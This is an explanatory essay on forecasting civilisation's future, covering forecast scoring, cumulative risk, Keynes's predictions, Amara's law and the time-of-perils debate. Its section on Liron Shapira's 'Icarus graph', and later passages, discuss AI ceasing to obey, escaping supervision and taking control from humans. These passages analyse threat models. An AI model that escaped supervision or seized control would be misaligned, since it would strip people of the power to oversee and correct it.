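# Forecasting civilisation's future over short, medium and long horizons, and when optimism or pessimism is justified

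## What a forecast of civilisation's future claims, and how it can be scored

A forecast of civilisation's future is a statement about how humanity as a whole will fare by some later date, such as whether people will be richer or whether a nuclear war will have happened. Economists, philosophers, AI researchers and newspaper columnists all make such forecasts, over periods ranging from a year to the remaining life of the sun. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019) treats the broadest version as a field of study, concerned with the path civilisation takes over the whole time it could continue to exist. Some paths stay close to present conditions, some include a catastrophe, and some involve radical technological change.

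Many people who write about civilisation's future expect things to improve for the next few years, expect the decades after that to be dangerous, and think nobody can tell what comes later. These are three separate claims, and each can be right or wrong without the others. Suppose a writer in December 2026 gives a 90% chance that global child mortality will be lower in 2031 than it is now, and a 10% chance that some catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity before 2056. A fall in child mortality would support the first forecast but provide almost no evidence about the second. The claim that nobody can tell what comes later describes the forecaster's knowledge, not the world. A writer who moves from "I can't see what happens after 2060" to "I fear what happens after 2060" is making a further claim and should give a reason for it.

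### Horizons by the calendar and by the threshold

The near term is roughly the next five years, the medium term is about five to thirty years ahead, and the long run is everything later. Counting from the end of 2026, the near term ends in about 2031 and the medium term in about 2056.

The horizons can also be defined relative to a transformative threshold, the point at which a technology changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The near term is the period before the threshold, when existing trends and institutions mostly persist. The medium term is the transformation itself, and the long run is whatever follows. For AI, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines the threshold more explicitly, as practically irreversible change that is broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society. A technology that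 transforms only one domain, such as warfare or education, falls into a lower category.

Converting one scheme into the other requires the date of the threshold, which nobody knows. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The same event could therefore fall within any of the three calendar horizons. He also allows for a "diffusion gap" between AI being able to do those jobs and AI actually doing half of them, with a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. If the threshold means a changed society rather than just capable AI, its date should include this gap. Adding his two medians moves the date from 2034 to the mid-2040s, though this is only a rough estimate because medians don't strictly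 add.

Any forecast for a calendar year combines the case where the threshold has been crossed by then with the case where it hasn't. For example, a writer might think there is a 50% chance that the threshold comes before 2035. She might also think life in 2035 has a 90% chance of being better than today if the threshold is still ahead, and a 50% chance if it has passed. Her overall forecast is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%. If she raises the chance of an early crossing to 80%, the forecast drops to 58%, even though she has only changed her mind about timing. Two people who seem to disagree about how good 2035 will be may actually disagree about when the threshold will come.

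The terms "near-term" and "long-term" also carry meanings that have little to do with time. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers in AI ethics use them to combine four things: how advanced the technology is, how far off its impacts are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. They give a case where this confusion did harm. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey evidence that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell had to point out that Bostrom's argument never depended on it arriving soon.

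*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) gives an example of the reverse confusion. The American B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and is due to stay in service through the 2050s. It could still be carrying targeting software from 2020 then. That software would be near-term technology, in the sense that people already know how to build it, but in use at a long-run date. The paper classes human-level AI as long-term because of its capability, although it could arrive within 25 years according to some of the estimates the paper collects.

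### The part of an outlook that facts cannot settle

Suppose a writer has fixed the date and the event. Calling the result good news takes a further step, and the philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, sets out what that step involves. On his analysis an argument for techno-optimism needs four premises:

- Facts: what the present or future facts probably are.
- Values: the criteria for deciding whether good prevails over bad.
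- Evaluation: the claim that, judged by those criteria, the facts come out well.
- Technology: the claim that technology plays a key role in making them come out well.

The first three come from Margaret Boden's 1966 account of optimism, and Danaher adds the fourth. The same template describes techno-pessimism if the evaluation is reversed.

Only the facts premise is a forecast in the ordinary sense. The technology premise is a causal claim, which evidence can support or undermine, though less directly. No outcome can settle the values premise, so two writers can agree on every forecast and still differ in outlook. Suppose both give an 80% chance that average incomes will be higher in 2036, and a 60% chance that machines will do most office work by then. One prizes leisure and material comfort, while the other thinks that people need work that others depend on, and that a simpler life is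 better than a richer one. The first will be hopeful and the second gloomy, although their forecasts will receive identical scores for accuracy.

Danaher's suggested reply to this sort of critic is "pluralistic overwhelm", which means choosing many values and arguing that things are improving on all of them. He reads Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* this way, since it presents many improving figures on life expectancy, disease, poverty and other measures. The strategy works well when every measure improves, but much less well for a forecast in which incomes and the risk of catastrophe rise together. Whether that future counts as better depends on how much extra risk a person would accept for higher incomes, and adding more measures won't settle that.

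Danaher defines an optimist as someone who holds that good outweighs bad, and he rejects comparison as the basis of optimism. He observes that a miserable world in which everyone gets one extra ice cream a week is an improvement but no ground for optimism, and that a verdict that depends on which alternative world one picks is too changeable to support a stance. Those are fair objections to a general stance, but they matter less for a forecast, because the forecaster can name the comparison and say how large a gap she expects. Readers can check "Median income will be at least 10% higher in 2036 than in 2026" but not "The good will prevail", and Danaher concedes that it would be very difficult to determine when good has come to outweigh bad. For anyone who wants to score forecasts, it is therefore more useful to define optimism as the judgement that a stated future will probably be better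 than a stated comparison. The choice of comparison can still reverse the verdict. For example, a person may expect 2040 to be better than today but worse than the 2040 that slower technological change would have brought.

Danaher also grades optimism by confidence, from the view that good will certainly prevail to the view that it possibly will. He thinks our knowledge of future technology is dubious beyond a few years, and that this counts against pessimists as much as optimists. He defends a modest view: it is at least possible that technology will help good to prevail, this depends partly on what people do collectively, and believing it makes them more likely to act. He may be right, but a claim that something is possible is compatible with every outcome, and the fact that a belief motivates people is not evidence for the facts premise.

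Haggstrom (2024), a mathematical statistician, uses "optimism" and "pessimism" to mean biased distortions of the evidence. He does allow people to ask whether erring on the hopeful side would have worse consequences than erring on the gloomy side. The answer can reasonably affect what people do about a 10% risk, but it gives them no reason to call the risk 5% or 20%.

### Scoring a probability

The most familiar test of the factual part of a forecast is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses an example from the Met Office, Britain's weather service. Over a long run of days with an 80% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 80% of them. One dry day after an 80% forecast shows almost nothing, so calibration is hard to test for civilisation's largest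 events, which rarely repeat.

For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the gap has a useful consequence, which is that honesty pays. Someone who really believes 90% can expect an average score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 by saying so. Claiming 100% raises the expected score to 0.10, and so does retreating to 80%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted exactly this. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, and complained that existing grading schemes tempted forecasters to play the system. (His original score added up both outcomes,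 rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. The figures here follow the modern version, which is half as large.)

Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to say 30% every time, and would score 0.21. That 30% is the base rate, meaning how often such events have happened in comparable cases. The actual forecaster did better, scoring just under 0.1, so he knew something beyond the base rate.

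Saying 30% every time would also have been perfectly calibrated, though, so calibration is a limited test of a forecaster. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart write the Brier score as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The refinement score measures how much outcomes vary among days that received the same forecast.

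| Forecast | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% before wet days, 0% before dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% before wet days, 25% before dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The 75/25 forecaster is badly calibrated because she is far too timid, but her Brier score is a quarter of that of someone who always says 50%. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather. Calibration is still worth having. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes it as a minimal "sanity check", which seems about right. A commentator who forecasts major wars each year at their historical frequency might pass that check for decades without ever warning anyone in time.

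Even so, the base rate is the natural place to start, and sometimes it is nearly all the evidence available, but it can be hard to estimate. Humanity has no past extinctions to count, so Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used how long it has survived. If natural hazards had carried a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending the species each year, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a one in a million chance of surviving its 200,000 years. The natural rate is therefore almost certainly lower. Only a species that has survived can make this calculation, which could bias the result. The researchers modelled this bias and found that it could overturn the bound only if intelligent observers almost never appear early in a species' history, which they consider implausible. The bound covers only natural hazards. Our ancestors' survival offers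 no similar reassurance about nuclear or biological warfare, which they did not face.

### Risk over many years

A yearly probability needs converting before it can speak to a horizon. If an event has probability f each year, the chance of avoiding it in any one year is 1 − f. The chance of avoiding it for T years running is (1 − f)^T, provided that f stays constant and the years are independent. The cumulative risk, the chance that the event happens at least once, is whatever remains:

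1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk gives a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of at least one occurrence over a century. Adding up the yearly risks would wrongly give 100%. The same calculation applies to a "100-year flood", which USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* defines as a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. Such floods come at irregular intervals. On the Danube at Passau, according to *100-year flood*, the gaps between them ranged from 37 to 192 years.

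The same 1% a year comes to about 5% over five years and 26% over thirty. A writer could therefore call the near term safe and the century dangerous without expecting the world to become more dangerous than it is today. Readers of such a split verdict should check whether it predicts a rising yearly risk or only a larger total over a longer period.

Small changes in the annual probability f matter a good deal over long periods. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* cites Metaculus forecasts that include estimates of 0.28% a year for a nuclear exchange and 0.92% for a nuclear detonation as an act of war. If those rates held for the rest of the century, the cumulative probabilities would be about 19% and 50%. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* says that cutting the annual probability to 0.04% would reduce the chance by 2100 to 1 in 33.

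However, the formula assumes that the yearly risks are independent and constant, and neither assumption may hold. Marginal Revolution's *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022) presents figures of this kind with a warning not to take them as exact about independence. If the yearly risk is not constant, but 1% for thirty years and 0.1% for the next seventy, the century's total is 31%, about half the earlier figure. Uncertainty about f also changes the answer. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, and stays the same all century. The average is still 1%, but the chance of catastrophe within the century is 43%, because in half the cases there is no danger at all. Anyone who uses a yearly estimate to make a claim about 2100 should therefore state what they assume about the risk in the years between.

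Scoring such estimates is harder still. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%, the risks over a century are about 63% and 10%. Yet after a year without a catastrophe, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference too small to notice in an average over many forecasts. Even thirty such years would be only weak evidence against the higher estimate, which implies a 74% chance of getting through them, compared with 97% for the lower one. To learn sooner which forecaster to believe, one would have to ask both about smaller events that come before a catastrophe and can be checked within a few years.

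## Why the verdict may change between the near, medium and long term

A constant yearly risk makes a century look worse than a decade simply because a century has more years in it. Writers who give different verdicts for different horizons usually mean something stronger. They think that the forces at work today will give way to others, so that good times will follow bad ones or the reverse. They therefore need a reason to expect the present forces to stop, and another to expect that whatever replaces them will push the other way. (The economist Tyler Cowen makes neither claim, since he holds that people can predict only the short term.)

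### Keynes's temporary slump

The British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) as the Great Depression was setting in. Many people thought that the growth of the nineteenth century was over and that the next decade would bring decline. Keynes thought they were mistaking a temporary problem for a permanent one. He blamed labour-saving technology, which was displacing workers faster than industry could find new uses for them, and a banking system that was keeping interest rates too high. Meanwhile, capital and technical efficiency were still growing. He estimated that if capital grew by 2% a year, the world would have seven and a half times as much after a century, and that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred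 years.

This argument works only if the causes of the slump fade, the causes of growth persist, and the slump does no lasting damage to growth. Keynes put no date on the recovery and said the near future was not his subject. That was prudent, because the Depression got worse after he wrote and a world war began nine years later. Neither event contradicts a forecast for 2030.

*The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares the forecasts with British data up to 2011, and the think tank Avenir Suisse has made a similar comparison for Switzerland.

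| | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | Britain (Crafts) | Switzerland (Avenir Suisse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living standards | 4 to 8 times the 1930 level | Just over 5 times the 1931 level by 2011 | About 6 times the 1930 level |
| Working week | 15 hours | About 35 hours for men in 2011, down from 48 in 1931 | About 35 hours after holidays, down from roughly 47 in 1930 |

Keynes's growth forecast has held up well. He expected living standards to rise four to eight times in a century, which means growth of between 1.4% and 2.1% a year. Britain averaged about 2% up to 2011, despite growing more slowly than most rich countries. Output per person is only a rough measure of living standards, and the forecast range is generous. But the forecast was still ambitious, because Keynes estimated that living standards in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold over the whole modern age, and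 he expected at least as large a multiple in a single century.

Keynes also made a bolder claim, that humanity might solve its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War broke the first condition, and world population has roughly quadrupled since 1930, so strictly speaking nobody can judge whether the claim was right. His growth forecast had no such conditions and held despite the war and the population growth, so growth proved more resilient than he had reason to expect.

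Keynes's forecast of working hours has failed. He thought that people whose needs were met would still want a little work, and that fifteen hours a week would satisfy most of them. He was extending a real trend. American full-time workers put in about 69 hours a week in 1830 and 47 in 1930, although another fall of the same size would have left them at 25 hours, not 15. If British men's hours keep falling by the same amount each year as they did between 1931 and 2011, they will reach fifteen a week in about 2140.

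Economists have suggested several reasons why the forecast was wrong. New products create new wants, people spend to keep up with their neighbours, and higher wages make time off more affordable but also increase the pay lost by taking it. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality instead, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. That can't be the whole explanation, since the well-off don't seem to have taken the leisure either. Crafts reports that highly educated British men now spend slightly longer in paid work than men with little education, and longer than highly educated men did in the 1970s. Education is only a rough guide to wealth, but if inequality were the explanation, we would expect the opposite.

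Crafts also offers Keynes a partial defence. A British man aged 20 in 2011 could expect 58% more hours of leisure and unpaid housework over his lifetime than a man aged 20 in 1931. About 70% of the increase comes in retirement, and Crafts thinks people keep working long hours beforehand partly to pay for it. However, Keynes did not forecast longer retirements, and Crafts has to guess what Keynes would have assumed about lifespans to make the comparison. It seems fairer to count the fifteen-hour week as a failed forecast and not to credit him with longer retirement.

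So Keynes was right about what growth would make possible but wrong about what people would do with it. He looked forward to the age of leisure with some dread, and wondered whether it would bring a general "nervous breakdown". His method supports a claim such as "incomes will be higher in 2056 than they are now" better than it supports claims about how people will live or whether they will be content. Even the income claim assumes that the causes of growth will survive until then. They survived the Second World War, but a large nuclear war might destroy them.

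Other writers have made the same form of argument with much less support. In *Humankind Is Particularly Good At Muddling*, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo (2007) described himself as a short-term pessimist and a long-term optimist. He feared that lingering anxiety about the year 2000 might lead a few people to attempt mass terrorism or a nuclear exchange, but he expected the anxiety to fade and humanity to muddle through as it always had. Unlike Keynes, who calculated where specific growth rates would lead after a century, Saffo gave no rate or date, and almost any future in which humanity survives would fit his prediction.

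### Amara's law

Amara's law says that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It concerns mistakes in people's expectations, not a change in the world's direction. Others named it after Roy Amara, who was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, but it may well be older. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* prints the recollections of Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo guessed that the remark first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. He added that Amara considered it an observation, not a law, and was never comfortable with the name.

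Futility Closet also quotes the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1965 was already repeating "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Ridley thinks people expect too much of an innovation over its first ten years and too little over its first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. Licklider's long run therefore falls within Ridley's short run. If the dates can be chosen this freely, the law will fit nearly any technology that eventually succeeds.

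Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column by an economist, offers a plausible explanation of why people might overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. It traces both errors to looking at the technology without the economy around it. Early on, enthusiasts overlook obstacles such as procurement rules, incompatible equipment and staff who like their existing routines. Later, people fail to foresee the cumulative effect of thousands of firms and users adapting. In one of the column's examples, MP3 files had solved the technical problem of moving songs across a network, but the licences and payment systems needed for a legal business did not exist, and the music industry went through years of lawsuits and falling revenue. An observer at that stage could reasonably have concluded that the technology was overrated. Over the next two decades,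 subscriptions and streaming changed how people produced, sold and found music.

Such examples are a biased sample because the technologies in them all succeeded. The same is true of Ridley's stories about steam locomotives, electricity and the internet. A proper test would start with a list of technologies drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed, then compare what people expected of each one after, say, five and twenty-five years with what happened. Nobody seems to have done this, and few of the necessary records exist. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) notes that most studies of technology forecasts cover horizons of only three to five years, and identifies perhaps two publications with data on accuracy beyond twenty-five.

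Two narrower tests give the law little support. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) used past trends to forecast the later progress of many technologies. If trend forecasts shared the bias that Amara described, actual progress would have exceeded them at long horizons. Progress was instead slightly slower than predicted, and for horizons up to eleven years the researchers could not distinguish the bias from zero. This is only indirect evidence, because the forecasts came from a statistical formula rather than human judgement. A technology can also improve as predicted while its effects on society are unexpected.

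Gartner, a consultancy, has for decades placed technologies on a "hype cycle" that runs from early enthusiasm through disappointment to wide use. The Economist's *Free exchange* column used Gartner's data and found that perhaps a fifth of the technologies followed that path. Of those that fell into disappointment, about six in ten did not recover. Home 3D printers and carbon nanotubes both caused excitement early on, but people who expected little of them in the long run have so far been right. Early disappointment with a technology is therefore poor evidence that it will matter later.

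Even if Amara's law were well established, it would not justify long-run optimism by itself, because it concerns the size of a technology's effects and not whether they are good. Someone who believes that people underestimate the long-run effects of AI has as much reason to expect larger job losses or a larger risk of catastrophe as to expect larger benefits.

### Shapira's Icarus graph

Liron Shapira's "Icarus graph" shows life getting better and better as AI improves, then collapsing once AI exceeds human control. Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about the danger of AI, describes this forecast in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, a livestream from June 2026. He compares it to the Greek myth in which Icarus flies higher and higher until the sun melts the wax in his wings and he falls into the sea. Shapira enjoys the benefits of AI himself, and says in *Living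 with a 50% P(AI Doom)* that if he were in hospital he would want his doctors to use the latest AI. He also gives a 50% chance that by 2050 humanity will have permanently lost more than 99% of the value its future could have had.

Good results from AI so far are only weak evidence against the Icarus view, which is that AI will be useful until it can outmanoeuvre humans and disastrous after that. Forecasters who hold the hopeful view, that AI will stay beneficial past that point, also expect faster medical scans and better coding assistants before it. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two views equally likely, and gives a good year for AI a 95% probability on the hopeful view and 90% on the Icarus view. After one good year, her probability for the Icarus view should fall from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.475), or about 49%. Good results are strong evidence against a different sort of pessimism,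 which is that each new model will do more harm than the last.

Philosophers and traders sometimes illustrate this with a turkey that a farmer feeds every day until he kills it. The turkey cannot learn the farmer's plans from a long run of good days. Shapira accepts the comparison and adds that with AI, each day is also better than the one before.

But the same reasoning would protect any prediction of sudden disaster. Someone in 1900 could have drawn an Icarus graph for electricity, and decades of electric light would have been equally weak evidence against it. The reasoning shows only that past benefits don't refute Shapira. Any reason to think he is right has to come from the mechanism he proposes.

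That mechanism works only if AI becomes better than humans at steering events from beginning to end, and if its present helpfulness depends on limits that will then disappear. Shapira points out that today's systems stop and wait for the next instruction, so nobody can tell one to make a billion dollars and leave it to do so. He expects a further breakthrough to remove this limit, and thinks AI will then stop being reliably obedient, particularly once AI systems are building their own successors. He acknowledges that he is predicting a discontinuity, which nobody can infer by extrapolating. The prediction that AI will become more autonomous is easy to accept, but he explains much less clearly why obedience should break suddenly at that point rather than weaken visibly or survive.

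Nathan Labenz, one of Shapira's hosts on the livestream, asked whether companies might have trained their models into a "benevolent basin", a stable pattern of good behaviour that would persist as the models grew more capable. He also suggested that humans might hand over control gradually, through a series of decisions that each looked sensible. In a gradual decline, people would probably see some of the damage before it became irreversible, so good results up to that point would be more reassuring than they are on Shapira's graph.

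Prakash Narayanan questioned whether losing control would be so bad. He argued that a farmer in Uganda already has very little control over the world economy and lives by trading with people far more powerful than he is, so it shouldn't matter to him if the buyer is an AI. Shapira replied that rich countries trade with the farmer because his land isn't worth the effort of taking it, and because they believe he has rights. A sufficiently powerful AI might be able to take the land easily and might not care about his rights, much as humans don't negotiate with cows over where they live. Shapira's argument is stronger, because although trade between unequal parties can be stable, Narayanan gave no reason to think the conditions that make it stable would last.

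Cases in which an AI system had a real opportunity to escape supervision would be more informative, because the two forecasters above would disagree about what it would do. Such tests are still imperfect, because a system too weak to succeed may behave differently from one strong enough to succeed.

Besides his 50% by 2050, Shapira gives about 40% for the same kind of disaster by the early 2030s. These figures imply that if humanity gets through the early 2030s unharmed, the chance of disaster between then and 2050 is 10 in 60, or about 17%. He warns that his estimates could be wrong by tens of percentage points, so the 17% is only rough. But on these figures, most of the danger comes within a few years, and a world that survived them would face a lower risk each year than it does now.

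### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis holds that the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, is high now but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and with it the means to destroy themselves. Some limit what they do and survive, while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the related idea that people now live at the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time. The two ideas differ because a century could be influential without being dangerous.

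Toby Ord, another philosopher, provided the best-known estimate in 2020, when he put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Suppose that this is the risk for each century and that it never changes. The chance of surviving ten centuries is then (5/6)^10, or about 16%. If the risk is one in six for a single century and 0.01% for each century after that, the chance is 5/6 × 0.9999^9, or about 83%. Other assumptions give quite different results:

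| Risk of catastrophe per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| One in six throughout | 16% | About 1 in 80 million |
| One in six for five centuries, then 0.01% | 40% | 40% |
| One in six for one century, then 1% | 76% | 31% |
| One in six for one century, then 0.01% | 83% | 83% |

The argument supports much hope about the very long run only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Even a later risk of 1% per century would leave civilisation only about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

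These are all probabilities as seen from today. People who had already reached the safe period in the last row would have a 99.9% chance of lasting another nine centuries. Humanity cannot be more likely to survive until 3000 than until 2100, because surviving until 3000 requires surviving until 2100. "Danger now, safety later" can therefore describe the risk in each century, or the prospects of a humanity that has already survived the dangerous period. Optimists who use it about the distant future should say that their optimism depends on humanity surviving that long.

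David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objects that the later fall in risk needs its own argument. People who think the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. The risk also has to fall by a factor of more than 1,600, from one in six to 0.01%. Ord estimates the risk from natural hazards alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 0.01% for the next century, so a total that low would leave almost no room for human-made dangers.

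Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, is mainly concerned with the value of reducing existential risk, which in his model depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. He assumes a 20% risk in each dangerous century and 0.01% in each century afterwards. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life as valuable as the present one. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only three such centuries. He calls the assumption of a short and temporary danger "questionable".

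Thorstad considers several reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is that humanity may grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord lists collective virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He notes that some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. If such a country came to care about everyone, not just its own citizens, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. Even on the generous assumption that the risk fell in proportion, it would still be about 0.8% per century, roughly eighty times the level the hypothesis requires.

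Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument from economic growth has more structure. In his model, society divides its workers between producing goods to consume (C) and producing safety (H). The risk of catastrophe at any time is

δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where δ, ε and β are constants. Risk therefore rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so it makes sense for them to shift work towards safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, and consumption does not raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it, the best allocation of resources drives the risk towards zero. Risk may rise for some centuries before it falls.

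Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but he has two doubts. The first is that in the model, consumption is the source of danger, whereas people who worry about rogue AI and engineered diseases think the source is technology. Technology helps to produce safety as well as consumer goods in the model, so the result doesn't automatically hold if technology replaces consumption as the source of danger. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The second doubt is that the result assumes societies allocate resources in the best way, when each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety and politicians face elections every few years. This doubt seems harder to answer, because Aschenbrenner shows that a rich society would have good reason to make itself safe,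 but not that it would do so.

Settling space might also lower the risk of extinction, since a disaster on one planet might spare the others. Thorstad replies that this mostly helps with natural hazards, which make up a very small part of the one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe that Ord estimates for this century. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues, against Thorstad, that settling space could still lower the risk of extinction.

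*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a broader reply, challenging the assumption of a constant risk. Some dangers last as long as people are exposed to them. Each year with nuclear weapons, for example, brings another chance of nuclear war. Other dangers come from a transition that happens once. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives, the danger may not recur, and such AI may be impossible to build. Repeating this century's AI risk in every later century would then exaggerate the total. This is a good point about any single transition, but Thorstad can answer that further inventions may bring transitions of their own, and a regular series of one-off dangers adds up to much the same thing as a constant risk. The reply works only if these transitions stop coming or something protects humanity from the later ones.

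One candidate for that protection is AI. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might neutralise the other threats. Thorstad mentions a similar idea in a footnote but sets it aside as too complicated for the paper, so his objections don't address the possibility that many of his opponents would put first. Shapira's graph turns down at the same event. In both forecasts AI takes control from humans, but they differ over whether it would be benign. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the reply was that the figure was a subjective judgement.

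Even a rough judgement of that size makes a large difference, because uncertainty about the rate of risk matters far more over a hundred centuries than over one. The same essay discusses the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the figure is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the true rate, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of it from the case in which the rate is 0.01%.

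The same calculation applies to the time of perils. Suppose a person gives a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it will stay at one in six permanently. Her estimate of humanity's chance of surviving a hundred centuries would be about 8%, compared with one in 80 million if she ruled out the fall. Almost all of that 8% comes from the possibility that the risk will fall, so changing the 10% to 5% or 20% would halve or double her long-run forecast. She would still put the probability of a catastrophe within those 10,000 years at about 92%.

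## Why forecasts get worse with distance, and what stays predictable

Forecasts get worse with distance even if the forces shaping civilisation never change. Small surprises accumulate from year to year, and the error from misjudging a trend grows with every year the trend is extended. The arguments for giving different verdicts at different horizons, by contrast, all depend on some change in those forces.

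### How errors accumulate

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly forecasts of technology costs get worse with distance in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They treat the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount (the drift, or the technology's usual rate of improvement) plus a random shock. Shocks do not fade in this model, so if a shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, next year's change starts from the higher price.

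A forecaster has to estimate the drift, which she does by averaging the yearly changes over the past m years. If a typical yearly shock has size σ, the expected squared error of her forecast τ years ahead is roughly

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out, so their combined variance grows only in proportion to time. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift. Estimating the drift by averaging m past changes leaves an error with variance σ²/m. The forecaster repeats that error every year, so after τ years the total error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Once the forecast reaches further ahead than her data reach back, the error in the drift adds more variance than the future shocks do.

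Suppose that shocks are about 10% a year (σ = 0.1) and that she has ten years of data (m = 10).

| Years ahead | τ + τ²/m | Typical error in log cost | Typical error as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 300 | 1.73 | 5.7 |

The typical error here is one standard deviation. If the forecaster predicts a cost of $100 in fifty years, there is about a two-in-three chance that the real cost will be between $18 and $565, a factor of about 5.7 either way. Forty years of data would reduce that factor to 2.9, provided the drift had stayed the same throughout. Even if she knew the drift exactly, the factor would still be 2.

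The direction of change can remain predictable long after the amount has become very uncertain. A cost that falls by 10% a year should fall more than 190-fold in fifty years, so a typical error of 5.7-fold leaves little doubt that it will be lower. A cost that falls by 2% a year should fall only 2.7-fold over the same period, which is less than the typical error, so a forecaster cannot be confident that it will fall at all.

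### How the model did on real technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by "hindcasting", which means forecasting from a past date as if later data were unknown. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, each using only six years of costs and looking up to twenty years ahead. Errors grew with distance at about the rate the formula implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as it predicts, probably because real shocks are correlated, with one bad year tending to follow another. Correcting for this would raise the twenty-year multiple in the table from 2.2 to nearly 3, and the fifty-year multiple from 5.7 to more than 10.

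With that correction, the model fitted the errors well at almost every horizon. The researchers chose the strength of the correction to match the errors, but a single value had to work for all twenty horizons, and it could easily have failed to. I'm more cautious about which technologies they included.

The test excluded 13 of the original 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen. That choice relied on the whole cost record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so the test may overstate how well the method would have worked in practice.

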